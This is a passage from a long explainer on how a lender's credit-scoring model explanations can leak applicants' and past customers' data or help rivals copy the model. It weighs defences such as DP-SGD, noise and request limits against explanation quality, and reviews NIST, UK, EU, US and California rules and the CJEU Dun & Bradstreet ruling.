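The lender can preserve more by replacing each account number with a pseudonym, a code calculated from the number and a secret key. An account gets the same code every time, as long as the key stays the same. Without a key, anybody could run every possible account number through the calculation and match the results. Changing the key every month limits what a thief could link, but it also hides attacks that last longer than a month.

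A pseudonym doesn't hide Ruth if the log also contains her income, debts, missed payments and years of employment. Instead of these figures, the lender could store four keyed codes for each application, each calculated from all the figures except one. Two applications that differ only in income would share the code that leaves income out, so the lender could detect probing without storing the income itself. A rival could avoid a match by changing two figures at a time. Ruth might also cause a match by trying out a higher income for honest reasons, so a match should lead to a review, not an automatic refusal.

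The log should record which type of explanation the lender returned, but not its values, which could give away the applicant's figures.

The lender could reasonably keep full log entries for a week, coded entries for a year and daily totals after that, with an exception for entries under investigation. It can check these periods by replaying the copying attack from Test 3 among ordinary applications and removing data from the log until detection fails. Some attacks will escape any log, since a membership attack may need only one query per person, and an attacker working from Ruth's leaked letter sends no queries about her.

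### The lender's joint check

Cresswell recommends automatically testing every aspect after every change. The lender would therefore rerun the privacy tests after each security change and the robustness test after each privacy change, using the same random split of customers.

After a security change, Test 1 should include the attack by Song and colleagues, which checks how much the score changes when someone alters a record. Training comparison networks each time takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes a less computationally demanding way to screen minor changes, so the lender can keep the full test for versions it intends to release. The lender should also repeat the full test with several training runs. The 2026 re-examination of the leading attack found that the people the attack flagged most confidently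 often differed from run to run, so a list of "exposed customers" from one run is unreliable.

To test robustness, testers take refused applicants from the held-out data and try to get them approved by changing their figures within a fixed limit, such as €200 for income and debts. They should use one attack that relies on the model's gradients and one that uses only its decisions. If the decision-only attack succeeds more often, or if allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, Boenisch and colleagues would suspect gradient masking.

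Invented results might look like this:

| Network | Members found at 1% false positives | Refused applicants whom testers got approved | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2% | 30% | Starting point |
| Adversarial training | 3.9% | 11% | Harder to game, but exposes past customers |
| DP-SGD, high cap | 1.1% | 52% | Easier to game, with no visible privacy gain against this attack |
| DP-SGD, low cap | 1.1% | 31% | Adds a privacy guarantee at little cost in robustness |

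A security team that ran only its own test would approve the second network, and a privacy team would see no difference between the last two. Using the same terms for attacks helps both teams. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) puts evasion (the use of adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks into one taxonomy. It is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, open for comment until 18 December. If the lender uses adversarial training and DP-SGD together, it has to test the combined network as well, because the separate results don't predict how the two will interact.

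## Limiting what explanations reveal, and the cost to those who need them

If the lender's tests show that its explanations reveal too much, it can add protections when it trains the network, calculates an explanation, answers a request or stores the result. A protection at one stage seldom covers the others, and some protections leave Ruth with vague or wrong reasons.

### What private training covers

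As noted earlier, DP-SGD also protects Karl's record from explanations that use only the trained network. The argument for this takes a few lines. Let M be the private training procedure, and let g be a program that takes a network and Ruth's application and returns an explanation. Pick any set of explanations S, and let T be the set of networks for which g would return one of them. Getting an explanation in S is then the same event as training a network in T, so

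Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(y)) ∈ S] + δ

Here x includes Karl's record and y doesn't. The explanations therefore have the same privacy guarantee as the network, however many the lender gives out. Researchers call this property immunity to post-processing.

Private training doesn't protect Ruth, because her application is an input to g and not part of x or y. The formula therefore doesn't limit what the explanation reveals about her. Private training doesn't keep the model secret either, because the guarantee still holds when g is a program that prints every parameter of the network.

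The program also must not go back to the customers' records, which is part of Ferry and colleagues' definition. Counterfactual software that searches among past customers violates this condition, and so does Shapley software that uses real customers as its reference.

This is easy to miss. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained networks with DP-SGD and then generated counterfactuals with NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations), a program they had also fitted to the training data. On brain-signal recordings, the counterfactuals raised the membership attack's accuracy from 26% to 43% at an ε of 1, and from 27% to 79% at an ε of 3. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that explanations can undermine differential privacy. But the guarantee never covered these counterfactuals, because the program that made them had used the records again. (The size of the effect is also uncertain, given the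 problems with the paper's measures described earlier.)

Private training protected well against attacks on explanations in tests where the explanations used only the network. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models with values of ε from 0.5 to 8. Their strongest attack then did little better than guessing, although some leakage remained at an ε of 8. The models kept their accuracy, but they didn't check whether the explanations were still good. According to Oksuz and colleagues, however, Liu and colleagues found that practical DP-SGD settings reduced membership leakage but could badly damage both accuracy and explanations. Huang and colleagues' use of pretrained models may explain some of the difference.

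Both studies concern people like Karl. For people like Ruth, *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers do not yet know how private training affects attempts to infer hidden attributes from explanations.

### Protecting separate reference data

Some explanation methods need real records to compare an applicant with. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed a method that protects those records. Like LIME, it fits a simple formula to the network's outputs near the applicant, but it does the fitting under differential privacy:

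1. Give each reference record a weight that falls with its distance from Ruth's application, and keep the weights low enough that no single record can move the fit by more than a fixed amount.
2. Start with a guess at the formula, work out how to improve it, add noise to that improvement, and repeat.
3. Subtract the privacy cost from a total budget that covers every explanation.

The proven limit on the error grows with the square root of the number of features and shrinks as the number of records or ε rises. The method therefore suits lending data with 40 features and 10,000 reference records much better than it suits photos with thousands of pixels.

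The main difficulty is the privacy budget. If each explanation uses an ε of 0.01 and the total is 1, simple addition allows 100 explanations, and a busy lender might refuse that many people in a day. Tighter accounting allows more, but the number is still limited. Patel and colleagues save some of the budget by giving a new applicant the explanation of an earlier, very similar one, which uses none of it. Otherwise, the software starts from whichever earlier formula fits best, so it needs fewer noisy steps. Stopping early also saves budget. In their example with 100 million records, taking 1,000 steps instead of 10,000 raises the limit on the error only from 0.19 to 0.22 and uses about a third of the budget. When the budget runs out, the software fits new explanations to the old ones instead of using the records.

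Reusing explanations has a drawback for applicants, since two similar people get the same reasons even if they differ in the one feature that mattered. Patel and colleagues found that the method also gives worse explanations when the underlying network has stricter privacy, because the network's noisier decision boundary is harder to fit.

The lender might avoid the whole problem by comparing applicants with an invented customer, for example one who earns €3,000 a month and pays €600 on debts. The comparison would then put no real record at risk. Ruth's Shapley values would show how she differs from this invented person instead of from the average customer, and the lender should explain this in its letter to her.

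### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to make explanations safer without retraining the model. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, their software searches for settings that leak less. For methods without such settings, it changes the finished explanation in three steps. Applied to Ruth's Shapley values of −5 for income, −3 for debts, −9 for missed payments and +1 for years of employment, the steps might look like this:

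1. Clipping limits extreme values. With a limit of 6, the −9 becomes −6.
2. Masking sets small values to zero. With a threshold of 2, the +1 becomes 0.
3. Noise shifts every value at random, giving perhaps −4.4, −3.7, −6.3 and +0.5.

Ruth's values no longer add up to her 16-point gap, and her missed payments no longer stand out much from her income.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% on three image collections, while reducing explanation utility by at most 3.3% on average. The table shows the percentage of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate for some of the individual tests. The last column is for networks trained with DP-SGD at an ε of 8 to 10, without the other measures.

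| Explanation method and images | Unprotected | Adjusted settings or explanations | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, CIFAR-10 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| LIME, traffic signs | 21.5 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Gradient, ignoring plus and minus signs, CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 62.3 |

The 62.3% for a network with differential privacy is consistent with the guarantee, which at an ε of 10 doesn't rule out an attacker finding everyone, even at this false-positive rate. The attack may also be partly detecting which collection a picture came from, which private training doesn't hide.

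The utility figure measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and counts less change as better. A method that gave every applicant identical reasons would get a perfect score. On traffic signs, masking alone worsened the gradient's score by 114%, while adding noise alone improved it by 88%. Ben Hmida and colleagues explain that the noise drowns out the effect of small changes to the input. So the lender can't tell from the 3.3% whether the reasons are still true of its network.

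Noise can quickly make an explanation like Ruth's letter false. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to her Shapley value for debts, a stranger who works backwards from it will typically be about €83 off, because 1.2 points correspond to €100. To raise the typical error to €250, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3 points, which is as large as the value. If the noise is normally distributed, about 16% of applicants in Ruth's position would then read that their debts had helped them. About a third would read that their debts had hurt them more than their income, when the opposite was true.

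Noise also protects less if the attacker can repeat a request, because averaging 100 noisy answers reduces the noise to a tenth. The lender can prevent this by drawing the noise once per application and returning the same explanation each time, which also keeps Ruth from getting different reasons on different days. An attacker could still submit many slightly different applications and average the explanations.

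### Measures that missed their target

A visible change to an explanation may hardly affect an attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which Yan and colleagues altered image explanations to hinder a rival copying the model. The copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on photos of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, and the altered explanations still contained most of what the rival needed.

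Other measures protect a model's confidence scores but not its explanations. MemGuard, an older defence, adds noise to the scores to mislead membership attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their explanation-based attack against it and still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 with four kinds of explanation. Oksuz and colleagues attribute this to the unprotected explanations, but that is probably only part of the reason, since a version of the attack without explanations was also strong. Either way, a lender that adds noise to its scores has to repeat Test 1 with the explanations included.

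Private counterfactuals have had more success against copying. Oksuz and colleagues review earlier work in which Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. Copies trained on the private counterfactuals were not much better than copies trained without any, and the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. Huang and colleagues cite another study, limited to logistic regression, in which private counterfactuals reduced what an attacker could learn about which records were in the training data.

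Noise in a counterfactual can mislead the applicant. Ruth needs an income of €2,800 and debt payments of €500 to reach the cutoff of 60. If noise lowers the income figure to €2,750, she can meet both targets in the letter and still score only 59.6. The lender should therefore run each noisy counterfactual through the network and send only those that would lead to approval. It could also aim above the cutoff to hide the exact boundary, but for each extra point Ruth would have to earn another €125 a month.

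### Limits on requests and stored reports

A cap on requests slows an attacker who needs many of them, but an attacker who needs only 40 can spread them over a few accounts. Oksuz and colleagues credit this argument to Aïvodji and colleagues, who made it about counterfactual explanations and didn't test it.

The lender can add protection by explaining only real decisions about people whose identity it has checked. A stranger then can't enter Karl's details to see the result, and a rival can't submit hundreds of invented applicants. But people also can't try out different figures before they apply, which some may want to do because a refusal would hurt their credit record. The lender could offer them a simpler calculator that doesn't use the network.

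Removing explanations from the web page altogether would still leave the route described earlier, in which an attacker derives them from scores or decisions.

None of this protects a letter after the lender has sent it. For stored explanations, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures: checking who is asking, giving staff access only to what they need, encrypting reports, limiting how long they are kept, and recording who opens them. These are sensible, but the paper argues for them without testing them on explanation reports. The lender could also store less. If it keeps Ruth's application, the version of the network and any random numbers it used, it can recalculate her Shapley values for an auditor instead of storing them in a customer file. The application remains as sensitive as before, but the lender has one fewer copy of the information to protect.

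Ruth may still post her letter on a forum, and no access control can prevent that. If she does, only the information the lender left out of the letter stays protected.

### Are the reasons still true, stable and usable?

Private training can change a network's explanations because it changes the network. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) compared explanations from ordinary and private networks that sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. The comparison covered three kinds of network, five explanation methods and values of ε from 0.4 to 10, and included only cases where both networks gave the same answer. The private networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all cases.

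The explanations differed greatly all the same. For two methods, including Integrated Gradients, the networks disagreed on more than 45% of pixels about whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. Coin tosses would disagree on about half. For the other three, Manna and Sett compared how the two explanations ranked the pixels that supported the answer, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

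tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was never above 0.32. Suppose Ruth's reasons, from most to least important, were missed payments, income, debts and years of employment, and a private network ranked them as income, missed payments, years of employment and debts. Two of the six pairs would have switched order, so tau would be (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

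Manna and Sett conclude that standard explanation methods don't seem to suit private models. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that two networks with the same design that give the same answer should do so for similar reasons. But a private network may rely on other parts of the picture, and then a different explanation is correct. Their results are good evidence that private training changes the explanations people get, but weak evidence that those explanations are false. The lender should also compare two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points to find out how much of the change comes from privacy.

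Cresswell cites Saifullah and colleagues, who found that DP-SGD severely degraded explanations across many kinds of model and data. Ezzeddine and colleagues found a milder effect on counterfactuals. On the brain-signal data, the average distance from a person's record to the counterfactual stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 as ε varied from 1 to 10. But the advice to each person can change even when the average doesn't. Ruth might get advice to earn €400 more from one private network, and to pay off €600 of debt from another trained on the same customers with different noise. Oksuz and colleagues cite a warning from Pawelczyk and colleagues that private training can shift the decision boundary and make advice harder to act on.

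The lender can check all three qualities on a few hundred refused applicants from its held-out data, before and after each protection:

- Truth: replace the feature named as the main reason with a typical customer's value, and see whether the score rises more than it does for the feature named last. For a counterfactual, submit the suggested figures and see whether the network approves them.
- Stability: request the explanation twice for the same application. Then train the private network several times and compare the main reason and the suggested changes each time. (These runs use up privacy budget if the lender acts on the results.)
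- Usability: show people their explanation, ask what they would change before applying again, and check whether that change would have helped.

The check on counterfactuals gives a clear yes or no. The check on attributions is less certain, because replacing a single figure can create an applicant unlike any real person, and Manna and Sett point out that no test of this kind is universally valid. Usability has to be tested with real people. According to Allana and colleagues, end users find feature attributions hard to understand, so exact numbers may help an attacker more than they help Ruth.

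### The lender's options for Ruth's letter

The table compares five things the lender could disclose. It assumes that the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and that whoever finds the letter has already learned the slopes and averages from practice applications.

| Option | What a leaked letter reveals about Ruth's debts | What a rival gains | Cost to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | €900 a month | Weights, from a few applications | Numbers that she may not understand |
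| Shapley values rounded to the nearest 5 | Between about €860 and €1,275 | The same, with more applications | Income and debts look equally important, and the values add up to −20 instead of −16 |
| Ranked reasons without numbers | More than the €650 average | Little, in tests that didn't include neural networks | No idea how much to change |
| One counterfactual, given as changes | At least €400, and that her score was 52 | A point on the decision boundary with each application | One route to approval, which may not suit her |
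| Full report for an auditor only | Nothing, unless the auditor's copy leaks | Nothing, unless the auditor's copy leaks | She depends on the auditor to find a mistake |

The wording of a counterfactual affects how much it reveals. Ruth knows her own figures, so "Earn €400 more and pay €400 less on your debts" is enough for her. If the letter also names the targets of €2,800 and €500, anyone who reads it can work out that she earns €2,400 and pays €900 on her debts.

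Offering only one counterfactual also reveals less to a rival. Oksuz and colleagues note that Aïvodji and colleagues found that offering several varied counterfactuals makes copying easier. But an applicant who can't raise her income would benefit from a second suggestion, so the lender could ask her which figures she can change and then search for a single counterfactual that changes only those.

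For most applicants, ranked reasons and one counterfactual are probably more useful than exact values, and they reveal less about the applicant. If the lender is mainly worried about someone copying its model, the counterfactual is the part to restrict. The lender has to test what the reasons and the counterfactual reveal together as well as separately, because an attacker who gets both will use both. The full report, with exact values, can go to an auditor, who needs them to check whether the applicant's simpler letter is true.

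### Protections and the five routes

In this table, "Karl" stands for anyone in the training data and "Ruth" for anyone whose decision the lender explains.

| Protection | Service returns the explanation | Attacker derives it from predictions | Someone's report leaks | Insider sees it | Lender publishes a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with DP-SGD | Protects Karl if the software uses only the network | Protects Karl | Protects Karl on the same condition, but not Ruth | Fails if the insider has the training data | Protects Karl if the summary uses only the network |
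| Private explanations (Patel and colleagues) | Protects the reference customers | No effect | Protects the reference customers, but not Ruth | Fails if the insider has the reference data | Protects the reference customers if the summary uses only private explanations |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Less membership leakage in tests on images; no guarantee | No effect | Blurs Ruth's figures, and her reasons | Fails if the insider sees the original values | Needs its own test before release |
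| Rounding, ranking or a single counterfactual | Less information per request | No effect | Reveals less about Ruth | No effect | Not applicable |
| Decisions shown without scores | Little effect if the explanation gives away the score | Attacker needs more queries | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Explanations only for verified applicants, with a cap | Stops strangers from entering Karl's details; slows copying | Slows it only if the cap also covers predictions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
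| Access controls and deletion dates | No effect | No effect | Fewer leaks from the lender; none prevented if Ruth shares her letter | Fewer people can look | No effect once people have copies |

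## What laws and frameworks require when the aims conflict

The lender can't choose freely among these protections, because the law partly determines what Ruth must receive. Most of the laws and official frameworks call for explanation, privacy and security together. Some don't say how to resolve conflicts between them, while others call for a balance, specify information that the lender may withhold, or send the dispute to a regulator or a court. EU law matters most here because the lender makes its loans in euros, but UK or US rules would apply if it also lent in those countries.

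### A list with no ranking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on the framework's aims, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
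5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and relates being accountable and transparent to all the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It doesn't rank explainability, privacy and security against each other.

NIST warns that addressing the characteristics on its list one by one won't make a system trustworthy, and that trade-offs are usual. The lender therefore can't rely on separate teams that each handle one item. Its first example is a conflict between interpretability and privacy. NIST also notes that privacy techniques can lower accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect fairness. DP-SGD, for example, can make a model less accurate for small groups.

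NIST's framework can fairly be criticized for recognizing the conflict without saying how to resolve it. In NIST's view, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but resolving it depends on the values at stake. The organization should make that decision openly and be able to justify it.

Suppose counterfactuals on the lender's web page raise the share of past customers an attacker can identify from 1.2% to 5.1%, but double the share of refused applicants who know what to change. The lender could follow the framework whether it kept or removed them. An auditor could fault the lender if it never measured the leakage or couldn't give its reasons, but couldn't use the framework to prove either choice wrong.

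NIST suggests that tracing a system's decisions back to subsets of the training data can help with transparency and accountability, but doing so can conflict with privacy. If the lender showed Ruth the past customers who most influenced her score, it would disclose their records. The lender could let only an auditor use the tracing, but the auditor would then see those records.

NIST is revising the framework, so the lender should write down which version it followed. In November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues published the draft taxonomy of attacks mentioned earlier. It also covers ways to mitigate the attacks and is meant to give later standards a common language. The lender can use that language to specify what an attacker might do, but the taxonomy doesn't determine how much explanation Ruth should lose to prevent an attack.

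### Balancing, with a written record

The UK's data protection regulator goes further than NIST by specifying where an organisation must record its reasoning. The Information Commission took over this role from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance on AI still carries the ICO's name.

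ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* tells organisations to balance competing interests and calls zero tolerance of risk unrealistic. The record goes into a data protection impact assessment, a document that most organisations using AI on personal data must write before they start. Among other things, the lender would have to:

- describe any trade-offs it made, with its method and reasons;
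- score each risk to people by its likelihood and severity;
- show that it considered less risky alternatives, and why it rejected them;
- record whether it eliminated, reduced or accepted each risk.

The lender can accept a moderate risk to Karl on its own, but if a high risk remains that it can't reduce enough, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

The ICO also expects organisations to ask for the views of the people whose data they use, unless there is a good reason not to, such as harm to security or commercial confidentiality. It suggests keeping two versions of the assessment, one with full technical detail for specialists and a simpler one that explains how a person's data leads to a result. The lender could give an auditor the technical version, with its leakage tests, and use the simpler one when it writes to applicants.

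The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had recognized by 2019 that explanations can conflict with privacy. Covington's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* (2019), a law firm's summary, reports the ICO's warning that detailed explanations might let someone infer private information about the people whose data was used to build a system. The ICO added that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk. It didn't mention that an explanation can also expose the person it describes.

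The ICO advised identifying the trade-offs, then looking for technical ways to reduce them, and having clear criteria and lines of accountability for the decisions that remain. Trying technical fixes first is sensible. Suppose the lender's web form accepts anybody's details, so a stranger can enter Karl's. By checking identities, the lender could remove much of the risk to Karl and still give Ruth her reasons. It can't credibly argue that it has to choose between protecting Karl and giving Ruth her reasons until it has tried that.

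UK law has changed since the ICO last updated this guidance in March 2023. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection regulation replaced the old rule on fully automated decisions that have significant effects. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), a draft guide to the new articles, lists those safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

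The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In mid-November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the finished guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow. For now, a UK lender has to rely on advice about trade-offs that predates the current law.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also relies on balancing. It classes most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. The lender is both because it built and uses its own network. Several articles are relevant to the conflict.

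| Article | Subject | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 10(5), in the original 2024 text | Sensitive data for bias checks | It may use data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and it follows strict safeguards |
| 13 | Transparency | Staff who use the score must get enough information to interpret it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The network must resist attacks, including altered inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality |
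| 78 | Confidentiality | Regulators and others who apply the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive |
| 86 | Individual explanation | Ruth can ask what role the AI played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were |

None of these articles ranks explanation, privacy and security. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to a rule for conflicts. It requires providers to consider how the technical requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance in meeting them. This covers a conflict between Articles 13 and 15, which are both among those requirements, but not Ruth's right under Article 86, which is in another part of the Act.

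The lender also can't refuse Ruth an explanation by citing Article 78, which governs how regulators handle the information they receive. Article 15 requires the lender to defend its network, but doesn't give it permission to withhold reasons from applicants. However, Article 86 allows exceptions set out in other EU or national laws.

The Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right. Article 86 is therefore most likely to matter when an employee makes the final decision using the score. If the network refuses Ruth automatically, she can already rely on the GDPR.

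The lender has some time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. The lender should get advice on whether the postponement affects Article 86, which is outside the chapter on high-risk systems.

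The lender should also check the amended wording on sensitive data before it collects group labels to test DP-SGD. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have extended the permission in Article 10(5) to more organisations and kinds of system. Even with permission to use ethnicity in a bias check, the lender would still have to collect the data, and applicants could decline to provide it.

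### Fixed duties and named exceptions

US federal credit law leaves less to judgement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific, principal reasons. Telling Ruth that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The duty to give reasons has no general exception for trade secrets, but it is fairly modest. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ruth's letter could name her missed payments and her income without giving a number for either, which would reveal much less than exact Shapley values. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted against her. Random noise could put the wrong reason at the top of the letter, and privacy would be a poor defence for that error.

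The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules explicitly to AI in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that, in the bureau's view, lenders owed applicants precise reasons even if their models were too complex for the lenders themselves to identify those reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exemption for complicated models.

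The CFPB's later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) concerns lenders that use AI and want to pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew many rules and guidance documents in 2025, so a lender should check this circular's status before citing it.

A more recent change to Regulation B affects the check on which groups lose accuracy. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* (2026) reports that the amended rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Previously, an applicant could challenge a practice because it harmed one group more than another, unless the lender had an adequate business justification and there was no less discriminatory alternative. Claims under Regulation B now require proof of intentional discrimination, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) by NCLC, a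 consumer-law organisation that opposes the change.

Suppose a US lender trains its network with DP-SGD, and accuracy falls by one point for white applicants and six points for Black applicants. If the lender didn't intend this disparity, Regulation B now offers the Black applicants little help. Other laws may still apply, but the lender has less reason under federal credit law to check for the disparity.

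#### California's exceptions

California has more detailed rules on what a business may withhold. They cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that makes significant decisions about people, including loan decisions. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's announcement *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

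The state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial-privacy law. That probably includes much of what a consumer lender collects, so the rules may not apply to Ruth's application. They are still worth studying because they state in detail when security and secrecy can limit an explanation.

Under the rules, which the CPPA (2026) publishes in full, a business has to describe the system before using it. A person can later ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in its decision. The answer must be in plain language. The business may leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise its ability to:

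- prevent, detect or investigate security incidents that affect personal information;
- resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions, or prosecute the people responsible;
- keep people physically safe.

The fraud exception applies to the broker who wants to know which figure to misstate. The lender has a good argument for withholding the exact cutoff for an unverified figure if it can show that disclosing the cutoff would help people lie to it. It would have a much weaker argument for hiding the fact that missed payments counted, particularly if it gets the number of missed payments from a credit bureau.

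It is less clear whether the security exception covers membership inference. The text refers to the confidentiality of stored or transmitted personal information. An attacker who uses explanations to work out that Karl was a customer has learned something confidential about him, but hasn't necessarily opened any stored file.

A business can't use the exceptions to reject a whole request because one part is sensitive. It has to disclose the rest and explain the basis for the partial refusal, unless a law prohibits that. If the lender withheld the network's weights, for example, it would still have to explain to Ruth, in terms she can understand, how it reached her score.

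Two procedural rules also limit leakage. The business must verify who is asking, which makes it harder for a stranger to get Karl's explanation. If the business used the system on someone more than four times in 12 months, it may summarize the outputs and the factors that mattered on average. A rival who collected many decisions under one name would then get less detail about each.

Before a business starts using such a system, or processes personal data to train one, it must also assess whether the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The assessment must cover the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and the causes of any harm to privacy. The results of the lender's leakage tests would belong in this assessment.

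The business initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and the applicant has no easy way to check. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, asked the agency to remove the trade-secret exceptions from the advance notice and the right of access, but the agency kept them. The agency can investigate complaints, though Ruth would struggle to complain about information she has never seen.

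### Disputes that go to an authority

In the EU, a company can't make the final decision on whether to withhold information. This follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment of 27 February 2025 that concerned a refusal much like Ruth's.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

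D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret freed it from telling CK anything more. An Austrian court rejected this argument in October 2019. D&B had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which wasn't enough for her to understand the result. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had already complied, even though D&B had disclosed nothing new since the ruling.

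CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. D&B had shown her a score indicating very good credit standing, but the real assessment had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert listed the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. D&B regarded the method as a trade secret, and the list of scores would have contained other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand.

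#### What the applicant must receive

The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. A company that makes a fully automated decision must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data went into the decision, even if the process is complex. The main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

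A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand it. This helps the lender, because Ruth's right to an explanation doesn't entitle her to the full list of weights, which would do the most to let a rival copy the network.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to explain how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the lender telling Ruth that it would have approved her if she had earned €400 more a month and paid €400 less on her debts.

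A counterfactual alone might not be enough. Ruth's counterfactual mentions her income and debts but omits her missed payments and her years with her employer, which also affected her score. Since she must be able to understand which data the lender used, the letter should name all four. Counterfactuals also create a risk for the lender, because they show rivals points on the decision boundary. The Court didn't consider this problem, but its wording allows other kinds of explanation.

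The words "actually applied" also limit how the lender can protect privacy. It can probably leave out detail that Ruth doesn't need. But if it adds so much noise that her letter gives the wrong main reason, the letter no longer describes the procedure that produced her score. The same concern applies if the explanation comes from a simpler model that imitates the network but often produces different results. The judgment doesn't mention either technique, so these are inferences from its standard.

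#### What happens to disputed information

Under the second part of the judgment, a company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It can allow full, partial or no disclosure of a particular item, but the applicant shouldn't end up with no information at all.

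An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow this, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case and a national law can't decide the outcome in advance. By the same reasoning, the lender can't adopt a policy of refusing every request that concerns its model.

This procedure resembles the earlier option of giving a full report only to an auditor. The lender could send Ruth a short letter and give the authority her exact Shapley values, the network and any other records it needs. Authorities can demand such information, and the GDPR binds their staff to professional secrecy. The authority could then check whether the letter is true, which Ruth can't do from the letter alone. The judgment gives her a separate right to check that the lender's data about her is correct.

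### What a court would need to judge leakage

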